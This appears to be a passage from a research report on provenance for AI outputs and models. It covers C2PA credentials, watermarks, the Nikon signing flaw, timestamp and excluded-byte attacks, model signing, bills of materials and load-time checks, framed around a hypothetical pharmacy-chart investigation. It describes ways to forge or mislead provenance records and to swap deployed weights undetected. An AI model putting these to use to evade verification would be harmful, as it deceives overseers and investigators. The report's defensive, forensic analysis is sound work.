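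Pixel watermarks also don't cover the assistant's written answer. Anthropic has begun to watermark text from its models, but Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, criticises the label as binary because it indicates only that someone used AI. Someone who found such a mark in the pharmacist's notes would still not know which model version had produced the dose.

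### Who controls the store

The repository's operator decides how long to keep a manifest and who can retrieve it. If the drug-information company runs its own repository, it can delete the manifest or refuse access. The investigator could then get an identifier from the watermark but couldn't retrieve the manifest. A manifest held by an independent body for a fixed retention period would be much better evidence.

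The investigator also has to know which repository to search. The Content Authenticity Initiative describes searching across several providers as a future extension of Adobe's system. Until that exists, a failed search in one repository would not rule out a record in another.

Looking up a remote manifest can reveal an investigation. C2PA warns that whoever hosts the manifest could log the IP addresses of people who view it. If the company is the host, an overseer's request could alert it before the overseer has asked for any other records. The overseer could avoid this by requesting those records first, or by using a repository the company does not control.

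Companies have a legitimate privacy reason to leave this feature off, because anyone with a copy of the chart might be able to retrieve a manifest that includes the pharmacist's prompt. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* recommends making soft bindings optional and explaining the trade-offs to creators. Masnick recounts a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker wants to send reporters footage anonymously, but her editing software uses C2PA and collected her name and email address when she installed it. A system that reliably reconnected every file with its history would help the pharmacy investigator but could expose the filmmaker's identity.

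### What provenance can promise

*Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security* is a commentary from RAND, a US policy research organisation. Rubinlake cites it as a warning against overstating the security that provenance systems can provide.

People who work for provenance companies have argued for the technology, though not in reply to RAND. Ibrahim (2026), an executive at the image authentication company Truepic, accepts in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* that authentication is "not a silver bullet". He argues that it still gives AI systems a firmer basis for decisions such as insurance claims, because it verifies an image's origin and whether anyone has altered it. Katz (2026), who works for the provenance company Encypher, argues in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* that provenance metadata might have reduced the harm from several well-known deepfakes,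 including fabricated audio that spread two days before Slovakia's 2023 election.

The field tests support Ibrahim's case better than Katz's. An insurer can require customers to take photographs in an app that signs them and sends them directly, so no social network handles the files. The deepfakes in Katz's examples spread widely online. Metadata could have helped only if the tools that made them had attached it and the platforms had kept it or acted on it. In the pharmacy case, the chart saved directly from the assistant is like the insurance photograph, while the copy on the social network is like the deepfakes.

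### What a missing credential means

The US Office of Research Integrity oversees investigations of misconduct in publicly funded health research. Its *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* suggests that once adoption spreads, missing provenance "may then raise concern". Missing provenance is still far from being a cause for suspicion in files from social networks.

A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose the investigator finds a chart without a manifest on a social network. Before considering the missing manifest, the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the company's service made the chart, and that otherwise it came from a service that never signs anything. If the company signs every chart but the network strips 95% of manifests, the investigator learns almost nothing from the missing manifest, which lowers the chance that the company made the chart from 50% to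 only about 49%.

The result is very different for a file that came straight from the company's server. If the company signs every chart and only 1% of direct downloads lose their manifests, the same reasoning lowers the chance from 50% to about 1%. This depends on the company's claim that it signs everything. An overseer can test that claim by making new charts with the assistant, saving them and checking for manifests. If they have none, either the signing has failed or the claim was false.

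## Can Content Credentials be forged or altered without detection?

A credential that survives publication can still mislead an investigator, even if it passes every check. In the pharmacy case, this could happen in three ways:

- False statement: the company signs a manifest that names DoseChart 2.1, but its servers had loaded a different model. The key and the signature are both genuine.
- Compromised signer: someone steals the company's key, or gets its service to sign a chart that the service did not make.
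- Faulty check: the standard or the checking software lets a change go unnoticed, or accepts a signature that it ought to reject.

C2PA can fix a faulty check by changing its specification, and a certificate authority can cancel the certificate for a stolen key. Neither step helps against a company that signs a false statement with its own key.

### False statements and misleading true ones

A valid signature shows who made a statement, but the statement can flatly contradict the file.

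Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, tested this with 500 images from Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model. They added an invisible watermark to each image to identify it as AI-generated, then signed two versions of the image with the same key. One version's manifest disclosed the use of AI. The other's described only an edit in a photo editor and left out the digitalSourceType code, an omission the researchers say the specification permits.

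All 500 misleading manifests had valid signatures. The researchers also uploaded one image to the Content Credentials Verify website, which labelled it as AI-generated with the honest manifest and as human-edited with the misleading one. Both times, the site warned only that it did not recognise the issuer of the researchers' home-made certificate. A company with a certificate from a trusted authority would not trigger that warning. The site did not check for the watermark.

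Nemecek and colleagues then tried a check that reads both the manifest and the watermark. An unmarked image matches about 128 of the watermark's 256 bits by chance, give or take a couple of dozen, so they counted a watermark as present only if more than 192 bits matched. Every marked image matched at least 90% of the bits, even after cropping or a simulated screenshot. The joint check classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including 2,000 in which the manifest and the watermark disagreed.

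That perfect score came from favourable conditions. The researchers used a single, unusually robust watermark that they had added themselves and knew how to read. They point out that if a weaker watermark had faded, the misleading manifest would have been the only evidence left.

A credential can also mislead when everything in it is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. In one scenario, someone uses AI to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph. The editing software truthfully records that AI changed the picture, but a website shows only an "AI" label, so viewers dismiss the whole photograph. Young and colleagues recommend showing the original image and the area that changed, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.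 An investigator whose main evidence is a pharmacist's photograph of the assistant's answer would need the same information.

In the reverse scenario, an attacker removes the credential from an AI-generated image and uses a stolen certificate to sign the image as a photograph. Detection depends on whether the owner has reported the theft and whether checking software takes account of the report. A 2025 case showed how serious this problem can be, although it did not involve a stolen key.

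### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that allowed its Z6 III camera to sign photographs, a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators whose work needs a high level of trust. By 4 September, the photographer Adam Horshack had got his camera to sign an image it had not taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), he used an ordinary camera feature, without breaking the cryptography. The image passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online check. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

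In both cases the camera, its key and its signature were genuine, but the camera could not reliably control what it signed. A company's signing service could have the same weakness. If the service signs any image that the company's other software sends it, an employee could draw a chart by hand and get a valid record attributing the chart to DoseChart.

Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack's forgeries failed when he forced a checking tool to look up whether the certificate was still valid. But the available tools did not look this up by default, so they continued to accept the forgeries. heise online's *Photo news* likewise reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images.

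Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing new pictures as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud service, which would have removed it. Nikon told photographers that the credentials on their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance, so honest photographers lost out too. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking tool, to make it look for revoked certificates by default.

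Almost a year later, the service was still disabled, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026), from October, lists no fix for it.

Other manufacturers have added safeguards. Before issuing a certificate to a Pixel 10 phone, Google requires evidence from the phone's hardware that the device is genuine and started up with approved software, and evidence of how recently it received security patches. This should keep out fake phones and tampered software, but it would not by itself have caught Nikon's flaw, because Horshack's camera was genuine and running Nikon's own firmware. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a check that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen.

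### What the 2026 security analysis found

The most thorough criticism of the standard itself is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency, which co-wrote the 2025 guidance on Content Credentials. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators (the software that checks credentials) and version 0.1 of C2PA's conformance programme.

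By their account, C2PA makes only two security claims. Validators should detect tampering with a credential, and they should detect changes to the file itself, except in any ranges of bytes that the signer has excluded. The researchers argue that a trustworthy system also needs three more properties:

- the signer and the validator agree on the trusted timestamp;
- all conforming validators reach the same verdict on the same record;
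- validators detect a change to any part of the file.

They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five.

Part of the evidence comes from formal analysis, a mathematical way of testing a protocol. Researchers write down the messages that the signer, the timestamp authority and the validator exchange, assume that no one can break the cryptography, and work out what an attacker could still achieve by intercepting or replacing messages. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski and Krawetz, 2026), the announcement of a February talk, reports that the signer and the validator are guaranteed to agree on the assertions, but not on the trusted timestamp. An outsider without the company's key therefore could not change "DoseChart 2.1" to "DoseChart 2.2" in the chart's manifest, but could interfere with the evidence of when the company signed it.

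#### Timestamps

The timestamp on a Content Credential can be replaced. The company's signature protects the manifest, and the timestamp authority's signature then protects the company's signature, but nothing the company signed refers to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the timestamp on an image, and the validators displayed the new date with no warning that it might not be the original.

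If the company had updated DoseChart at noon on 3 June, the time of signing could decide which weights the investigator examines. The company's signature does protect the creation time in the manifest, 10:14, but that time is only the company's claim. A genuine timestamp from an honest authority is good evidence that the signature existed by the stated time. But the timestamp on a particular copy may not be the original, so the investigator should compare it with earlier copies or with a log that the company does not control.

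#### Revoked certificates

When a company reports a stolen key, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate, but this protects people only if their software detects the revocation. C2PA made checking for revocation optional because of privacy concerns. It allows only the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which the software queries a server about one certificate at a time, revealing what someone is checking. It forbids the main alternative, a downloadable list of all revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the list would protect privacy better because the software can search it without revealing which certificate it is checking.

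In September 2025, PetaPixel reported Nikon's decision to invalidate the certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation itself to November, tested one of Horshack's forged images months later. Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation.

According to the researchers, this weakness defeats all five security goals. Someone with a compromised key can sign any record, and validators may accept it even after the owner has warned everyone. The weakness probably also explains why the researchers' verdict became harsher. In February, Golaszewski and Krawetz credited C2PA with making assertions tamper-evident, but in April the full team concluded that it did not achieve even that. The formal result about assertions assumes that the signer's key is still secret.

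#### Excluded bytes

C2PA lets signers exclude data other than the manifest from an image's hash, so that a photographer can later remove private details such as a location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes the location. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed photograph, and a conforming validator accepted the file and displayed the false location. C2PA had listed the Pixel 10 at its highest assurance level, so a high level does not mean that every detail a validator displays is protected.

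Someone could change the model name in the dosing chart without detection if the company wrote it only in an ordinary metadata field and excluded that field from the content hash. Putting the name in an assertion would protect it, because the signed claim contains the assertion's hash. Software that displays both kinds of data side by side could make them look equally reliable.

#### Conflicting verdicts and expiry

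Golaszewski and colleagues found that validators can give conflicting results on whether an image is valid and whether AI made it. They blame missing information, such as the version of the specification that a claim follows, and rules that let validators ignore malformed fields. In a dispute over the dosing chart, the company and the investigator could each cite a conforming validator whose result supported their side. Anyone who presents such a result as evidence should therefore state the validator and version they used and whether it checked for revocation.

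A credential's validation result can also change over time. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They note that US rules require some election records to be kept for 22 months and some financial records for 25 months. A lawsuit over the child's injury could easily take longer, so the investigator should check the chart's credential as soon as possible and keep the full result with the file.

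The conformance programme was supposed to prevent some of these problems. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, it relies largely on companies' own reports of compliance, does not examine a product's source code or how it works, and sets no security requirements for validators. Young and colleagues describe the programme more favourably, as a transparent, industry-wide assurance process. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so theirs is not an outside view, but they too want C2PA to commission continuing attacks on its own specifications and products to find weaknesses.

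### C2PA's answers

C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply to the analysis. It addresses some of the criticism in its existing documents by promising less than the critics want. C2PA lists known threats and countermeasures in its *Security Considerations*, but says it does not assess how likely the threats are.

The privacy argument for optional revocation checks has some support. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, compares the Maryland team's findings with research on surveillance risks and reports that websites for checking credentials receive the whole file, the user's IP address and the time of the check. Even a validator that ran on the user's own device contacted a server every minute during a session. This is a risk for a journalist in a war zone or an investigator who does not want to alert a company.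 But the privacy argument does not explain why C2PA forbids the downloadable list, which would reveal less.

Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but their summary does not identify which ones. They say version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns. Google's first Pixel 10 software left important camera metadata out of the signed claim, according to the February talk. Google may have changed this since, but the location was still unprotected in the Pixel 10 Pro photograph that the team altered. Young and colleagues describe a different improvement in version 2.3, which lets signing certificates reflect how secure the signing environment was. Validators could use this to treat a record from a protected data centre differently from one made on an ordinary laptop, but C2PA had not yet issued guidance on how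 to show users the difference.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses, including legal evidence. Their advice seems right if the credential is the only evidence. In the pharmacy case, the credential would still be a useful lead, because the investigator would know which company, product and time to ask about.

### What high confidence requires

Young and colleagues propose that public tools display only results that meet a standard they call high-confidence validation. A file qualifies if its attached manifest passes every check, or if a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. The copy of the dosing chart that the social network resized does not qualify by the second route, because its hash no longer matches. Young and colleagues would not show the public such a weak result, but they recommend that companies make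 weaker signals available to forensic investigators.

For media that Microsoft itself generates and signs online, they make the stronger claim that the assertions are also accurate. They reason that a data centre has many layers of security and that its administrators are "motivated and can be trusted" to run the service properly. This assumption is reasonable when Microsoft is defending its records against outsiders. But an overseer investigating the company that runs the service cannot make it, because the company's honesty is part of what the overseer has to establish.

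Devices that work offline are weaker still. The owner of a PC usually has full control over it and can alter or replace the program that writes the manifest. Hardware can stop someone from copying the signing key, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program from using the key on the device. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline devices cannot support high-confidence results, and they recommend that manufacturers build protected areas into the hardware. They consider the problem more manageable on phones, which can report whether the expected signing program is running unmodified.

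This would matter if the drug-information company sold a version of its assistant that ran on pharmacies' own PCs. Even an honest company could not be sure that a manifest from one of those PCs named the right model.

### Signing the wrong model name

The standard doesn't stop a company from signing the wrong model name. A company with a trusted certificate and a high assurance level can still write "DoseChart 2.1" on a chart from a cheaper model.

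A company could also sign the wrong model name by accident. Suppose an engineer typed "DoseChart 2.1" into the signing software's settings, and nobody updated the setting when the company deployed version 2.2. Every later chart would have a valid signature but the wrong name. The company could prevent this by having the signing software read the name and the hash of the weights from the program that loads the model. That would reduce mistakes but not fraud, since the company controls both programs.

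The pharmacist has only the chart, so could not show that the name was wrong. The people who could are those with separate evidence of what happened:

- an employee with access to the deployment log;
- a cloud provider that kept its own record of which files the company's servers loaded;
- an outside image service whose logs or watermark show that it made the chart.

The watermark is useful only in some cases. If the company rented an image generator and signed the result as DoseChart's work, the generator's watermark might contradict the manifest, as in the tests by Nemecek and colleagues. But if the company swapped one of its own models for another, neither model's output would carry another company's watermark, so the investigator would need to test the service from outside or examine the company's systems.

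Even against good evidence, the company could claim that someone else had used its key. The Nikon case makes that defence more plausible because it shows that a genuine signer can produce a record its owner never intended. The investigator could ask when the company reported the problem and whether its service had logged a request matching the pharmacist's chart. The defence would be hard to believe if the log contained the request and the company had not mentioned a stolen key until the investigator called.

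## What do model signatures and bills of materials record?

Unlike a Content Credential, which describes an output such as the dosing chart, a model signature covers a hash of every file in the model. An investigator can therefore use it to establish exactly which stored weights they are looking at. Tracing the model's lineage requires further records, in which most of the useful fields are optional.

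### Signing a model's files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group for open-source software security, publishes the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the format works for models of any type and size.

A model is usually a folder of files. The folder contains the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model processes. If the drug-information company signed its folder with OMS, the process would run like this:

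1. The signing software computes a hash of each file.
2. It writes a manifest that lists every file with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature together in a separate file, which the company stores beside the model. The model's own files do not change.
5. Anyone who later receives the folder checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. Verification succeeds only if every file matches.

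Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with Granite 3.2, a small language model from IBM. The user signs the model's folder, deletes the configuration file and checks the signature again. Verification fails with the message "Signature mismatch", although the weights are intact.

Older signing methods suit models less well. If a company signs the whole folder as one block, it must process tens of gigabytes again whenever it edits a small file. If it signs each file separately, someone can combine the weights of version 2.1 with the configuration of version 2.0, and every signature will still verify. A signed list avoids both problems. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that the software can compute a root hash, a single value that stands for the whole model. The company could record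 that value in its deployment log.

OMS protects only the files in the folder. If the assistant's system prompt is part of the service's code, someone could change the prompt, as happened with Grok, and the model's signature would still verify. The company could prevent this by saving the prompt as a file in the folder before signing.

### Signing with an account

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, avoids long-lived private keys, which can leak, by tying each signature to an online account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a developer or an automated training process first proves its identity. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that names the account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the model and records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log.

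People can still verify the signature years after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows when the model was signed. This avoids the expiry problem that affected the Arizona image. The log also makes it hard for a rogue employee to secretly release a model in the company's name, if someone at the company watches it.

The date is the most valuable part for the investigator, because a log entry from May would show that the company had signed those weights before the child fell ill.

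However, anyone can sign any model. In Red Hat's demonstration, the user downloads IBM's model and signs it with their own account. The resulting signature is valid but shows only that the user vouched for those files. Recipients therefore specify the account they expect, such as an email address, and the checking software rejects other signers. The investigator would still have to show that the account belonged to the company. A signature made by an automated process can be more informative, because its certificate can identify the exact script that ran and its version.

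Companies can also use OMS with their own keys or with ordinary certificates. Those signatures have no entry in Sigstore's log, so the investigator would need other evidence of the date.

### Whom to believe

CoSAI divides signed statements about models into three kinds:

- integrity claims, which give the model's hash;
- provenance claims, which name the process that produced the model and the inputs to that process;
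- property claims, which state some other fact about the model, such as its score on a test.

Each claim ends with "as attested by identity A". CoSAI calls this the claimant model. The producer makes claims, and the recipient decides which identities to trust before checking any signature. If a claim turns out to be false, the recipient can stop trusting whoever made it.

The claimant model works well for a pharmacy chain choosing between suppliers, because the chain can take its business elsewhere. An investigator arrives after the harm and can't choose to believe someone else, but does gain a named party for every statement. A signature can clear a producer of blame for changes that someone else made later, but it also ties the producer to the released model if that model was already faulty. CoSAI therefore goes too far when it suggests that signing makes producers "immune to claims of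 negligence or liability".

Outsiders can sign claims too. A testing laboratory might attest that the model with a given hash correctly answered 490 of 500 questions about children's doses. That claim would apply only to the model with that hash, not to a compressed version of it.

OMS mainly supports integrity claims. Its format reserves a section for other details, but Maruseac and colleagues describe support for training data, model versions and similar information as future work. A company that wants to sign a provenance claim today therefore needs another format.

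### Who built the model, and from what

The open framework in-toto provides a common structure for signed statements about software. Each statement identifies one or more files by their hashes and contains a claim about them, called a predicate. in-toto publishes standard predicates for common uses. An OMS manifest already has this structure, so the same tools can handle a model's signature and a statement about how the model was made.

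SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for that purpose. Its designers had ordinary software in mind, where a "build" turns source code into a program. For the company's fine-tuning run, the record might contain:

- the build type, which is the fine-tuning procedure;
- the external parameters, which are the settings that the company's engineer chose, such as the name of the base model;
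- the builder, which is the platform that carried out the training;
- the dependencies, which are the files that the run used, such as the base model and the pharmacy questions, with their hashes.

SLSA requires a record to include the build type, the external parameters and, from its first level up, the builder's identity. Dependencies are optional, and even at Build Level 3 a complete list of them is only a "best effort" goal. The base model's hash belongs in that optional list. A record could therefore meet SLSA's requirements while identifying the base model only by name, and that name might refer to different files at different times.

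The record's reliability depends on the builder, which writes it. A company that trains on its own servers is both the builder and the party under investigation. If it instead rents a training platform from a cloud provider, and the provider writes and signs the record, the company can't easily substitute a more convenient base model. Under SLSA, recipients should accept only specific pairs of signer and builder, so the company could not, for example, sign a record in the cloud provider's name.

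### What a bill of materials lists

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of a model's components, such as its base model, datasets, software and licences. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both began as formats for ordinary software.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group extended SPDX to AI. The group considered 103 possible fields. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has 20 fields for AI models, five of them required, and 18 for datasets, six of them required. The group kept the number of required fields small because it prioritized adoption over completeness, and it preferred details that projects were likely to have already. ISO/IEC has since taken up SPDX 3 as a draft international standard.

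The required fields would help the investigator only a little. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* requires a supplier, a download location, a version, a purpose and a release time. SPDX's *AI* page adds the licence that the supplier declared and the licence that the bill's author concluded applies. SPDX has a format for hashes, but none of these required entries is a hash or the name of a base model. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* page gives fine-tuning as an example of what developers can describe in a free-text field. The company could write "fine-tuned from an open-weight model on pharmacy questions", which a person could read but software could not trace to particular weights.

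The table compares the records that the company could make about its own model.

| Record | Required | Optional | Where the base model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | The hash of every signed file, and a signature on the whole list | Annotations, which OpenSSF plans to develop | No dedicated field |
| SLSA provenance | Build type, external parameters, builder | Dependencies, internal settings, start and finish times | Its name may be a parameter, and its hash is an optional dependency |
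| SPDX entry for an AI model | Supplier, download location, version, purpose, release time, two licence entries | Test metrics, field of use, safety risk assessment, description of training | The free-text description, or a link to a separate entry |

CycloneDX has official property names for a model's learned parameters, hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses), tokenizer and prompts. A company that recorded its system prompt there and issued a new bill of materials after each change would leave evidence of the kind of change that affected Grok. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that organisations tend to choose SPDX for licensing and provenance, and CycloneDX for tracking security vulnerabilities.

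Anyone can edit an unsigned bill of materials. Sigstore's Cosign tool works with both formats and with in-toto statements, so a company can attach a signed one to its software.

### Following the pharmacy model back to its base

Suppose the developer of the open-weight model signed it with OMS before publishing it, and the company checked the signature before fine-tuning. The investigator now has a folder of compressed weights, and the table shows which signatures are useful.

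| Files | Base developer's signature | What the company needs to add |
|---|---|---|
| The original download | Verifies, if the company kept every file unchanged | Nothing |
| The fine-tuned model | Fails, because the weights have changed | A new signature, and a statement naming the base model, the dataset and the training process |
| The compressed model | Fails for the same reason | A new signature, and a statement naming the fine-tuned model and the compression process |
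| The base model with a separate adapter | Verifies for the base files only | A signature on the adapter, and a statement that the service uses the two together |

A failed signature check here means only that these are not the files the base developer signed, and it is not a sign of wrongdoing. CoSAI says that a producer must make a new signature for every derived model, whether made by retraining, fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or another technique.

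New signatures alone would leave the investigator with three models from two signers and nothing to connect them. Provenance claims supply the connection, as long as they identify each input by its hash. With invented hashes, the search would work like this:

1. The investigator hashes the compressed folder and gets a root hash that begins c41f.
2. A statement signed by the company says that it made model c41f by quantising model 9b07 to four bits per weight.
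3. Another statement says that it made model 9b07 by fine-tuning model e230 on a dataset with a given hash.
4. The base developer's own signature covers model e230.

CoSAI calls this signature chaining and places it at the second of three maturity levels, above basic signing. The highest level adds structured details about development and lets an organisation apply its rules automatically, for example by rejecting any model trained on data it does not trust.

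If the company signed nothing about fine-tuning, no record would link model 9b07 to its base, and the investigator could see the gap and ask for the missing step. A false link is harder to notice. If the company had trained 9b07 from a different base, it could still name e230 in its statement. The base developer's signature would verify, since it shows only that the developer released e230, not that the company used it.

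The investigator can test some links without relying on the company's word. If the compression tool gives the same result every time, running it again on model 9b07 should produce a model with the hash c41f. This works only if the company kept the fine-tuned model. Many companies might delete it to save space, and the statements would then refer to a file nobody can examine.

Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly, but it sometimes leaves parts of a model unchanged. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes software that can hash each layer of a model separately as well as the whole model. If the company froze the early layers and trained only the later ones, the frozen layers in models e230 and 9b07 should have the same hashes. An investigator could make that comparison even if the company had signed nothing, because anyone can download the base model. Quantisation changes the stored numbers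 throughout a model, so the method would not work on the compressed version.

If Cursor deployed new weights every five hours, it would need new signatures and provenance claims four or five times a day. A company could manage that only if its training software wrote and signed the claims automatically.

CoSAI also warns that suppliers will work at different levels for some time. If the base developer had not signed its model, the company could record and sign the hash of the copy it downloaded. The investigator could compare that hash with the hash of the developer's public copy, if the same version was still online.

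### Atlas

*Atlas*, a research framework from Intel Labs, produces such a chain automatically and reduces the need to trust the company's own claims (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025). It combines C2PA-format manifests, a transparency log based on Sigstore's, and a trusted execution environment. This environment is a protected part of a processor that can produce a report, signed under the manufacturer's key, of what code it has loaded.

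If the company fine-tuned its model on a platform that used Atlas, the platform's software would hash the base model and the dataset as they entered the process. Training would run inside the protected environment. When training finished, Atlas would hash the new model, record the settings and sign everything with a key created inside that environment. The signed record would also contain the hash of the record for each input that had passed verification. The compression step would produce a signed record in the same way, so each record would point to the one before it.

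A verifier then confirms that the expected parties signed the records and that the files match their recorded hashes. It examines the hardware's report on the software that carried out each step, then follows the chain back as far as its own policy requires. For example, a regulator could set a policy of rejecting any medical model whose chain doesn't reach a signed base model.

Atlas comes closer to meeting the investigator's needs than the claimant model does, because Spoczynski and colleagues consider dishonest producers who leave out or misstate what went into a model. But they assume that the log's operator, the verifier and the hardware are trustworthy, and they exclude physical attacks on the hardware. Atlas can attest only to steps that run inside it, so if the company trained a model elsewhere and brought it in as a finished input, the chain would start with that finished model.

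Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype of Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and BGE rerankers, which sort search results. In preliminary tests, it added less than 8% to training time, and checking time grew in proportion to the model's size. The prototype used an Intel technology that protects work on the main processor, but companies train large models mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), where the researchers say attestation remains difficult.

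Spoczynski and colleagues wrote their own software library for Atlas because they found little support in C2PA's own tools for making C2PA manifests for models. The public version, *atlas-c2pa-lib* (2025), includes an example manifest with one hash for the model and another for a training dataset. Its latest listed release is from August 2025, and its developers warn against using the code in production.

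### Which publishers sign their models

The clearest case of adoption is NVIDIA, which distributes models through its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025, and describes NGC as the first major model hub to offer signing. In its security documentation, however, NVIDIA says only that it has "started signing" models in the catalogue, with complete coverage as an eventual goal. An investigator should therefore check whether a particular model is signed.

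NVIDIA signs a model just before publication. CoSAI would prefer a signature at the end of training as well, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. The signer is not always the model's developer. NVIDIA gives Llama 3.1, which Meta developed, as an example of a signed model. Users check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it shows that NVIDIA published those files. Unless Meta has made its own statement, users have to rely on NVIDIA's claim that the model came from Meta.

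Google's security team tried a different arrangement with Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experimental prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account. Kaggle then verifies the signature and shows the model as signed. Access controls stop outsiders from signing on behalf of an organisation, so a stranger could not sign a model as Meta. But someone could upload a copy of another developer's model under their own name and get a valid signature.

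Both projects concern models that people download. The drug-information company's customers, the pharmacies, never receive the weights of DoseChart 2.1, so they can't check a signature on them. The company therefore has little commercial reason to sign the model unless a contract or a law requires it.

### Whether services check signatures when they load a model

A signature protects a service only if the service checks it. CoSAI recommends checking it as close to use as possible, ideally just before the software loads the model from disk. Most of the serving tools that researchers and vendors have described leave this step to the user.

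Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on groups of servers. Usually, each new copy of a service downloads its model from online storage when it starts. KServe does not check the download against a hash or a signature. If someone replaced the weights in storage, the service would still start and answer questions with the replacement.

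Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, proposed a fix that the project's community was still reviewing. The operator would specify an expected hash, an expected signer or both. In strict mode, the service would refuse to start if the check failed or could not run. The hash check adds little time if it runs during the download. For a 140-gigabyte model, it added less than 0.1% to a transfer of about 37 minutes, while hashing afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes.

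Suppose the company withdrew DoseChart 2.0 because of a dosing error, and an engineer later restored it by mistake. A check for the company's signature would pass, because the company had signed version 2.0. It could also pass for a different model from the same company. A check for one exact hash would catch both mistakes. Kliukovkin's proposal would also let operators specify the model's name and version. After any of these checks, someone with access to the server could still change the files.

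Companies can package a model as a container image, just as they do with ordinary server software. Existing tools can in principle verify such a package before the service starts, although Kliukovkin notes that these tools need custom configuration for models packaged in the newest way.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on for Kubernetes, the server-management software that KServe also uses. The add-on verifies a model's signature and blocks the service from starting if verification fails. Its developers described it as an early version. It checks only services that an engineer has labelled. If an engineer adds the label after a service has started, the add-on ignores it until someone recreates the service.

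According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's serving software automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums, which are hashes used to detect errors or changes, but users have to check the signature manually. They look up which version the service uses, download that version and its signature, and verify the downloaded copy. The result applies to the running service only if the service loaded the same files.

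Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to close part of this gap by checking models as they enter a GPU's memory. Ordinary hashing runs on the main processor, and they report that it can take up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters. Sentry hashes the model on the GPU and was up to 269 times faster than their baseline. It protects an honest operator against tampering in storage or in transit, but it assumes the operator runs the check properly.

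A loading check could still produce useful evidence if the company logged the server, the time and the model's root hash. The investigator could then trace that hash through the signed statements to the base model. However, the company controls both the check and the log, so stronger evidence would have to come from an outside party or from hardware the company cannot tamper with.

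## How complete and accurate are the records of model lineage?

An investigator who has the hash of a deployed model can trace it back to its base model only if someone recorded each step in between. Most of the evidence on how often people record these steps comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Publishers there can list the base model, training datasets and licence in the metadata on a model's page, but many leave these fields blank.

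### What publishers declare

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports on the metadata of 1,922,385 models, collected from the site in August 2025. The metadata listed a base model for 29.6% of the models and training datasets for 7.1%. Some models are trained from scratch and have no base model, so fewer than 70.4% of the records omit one that exists. Every trained model has training data, so a record that lists no datasets is incomplete.

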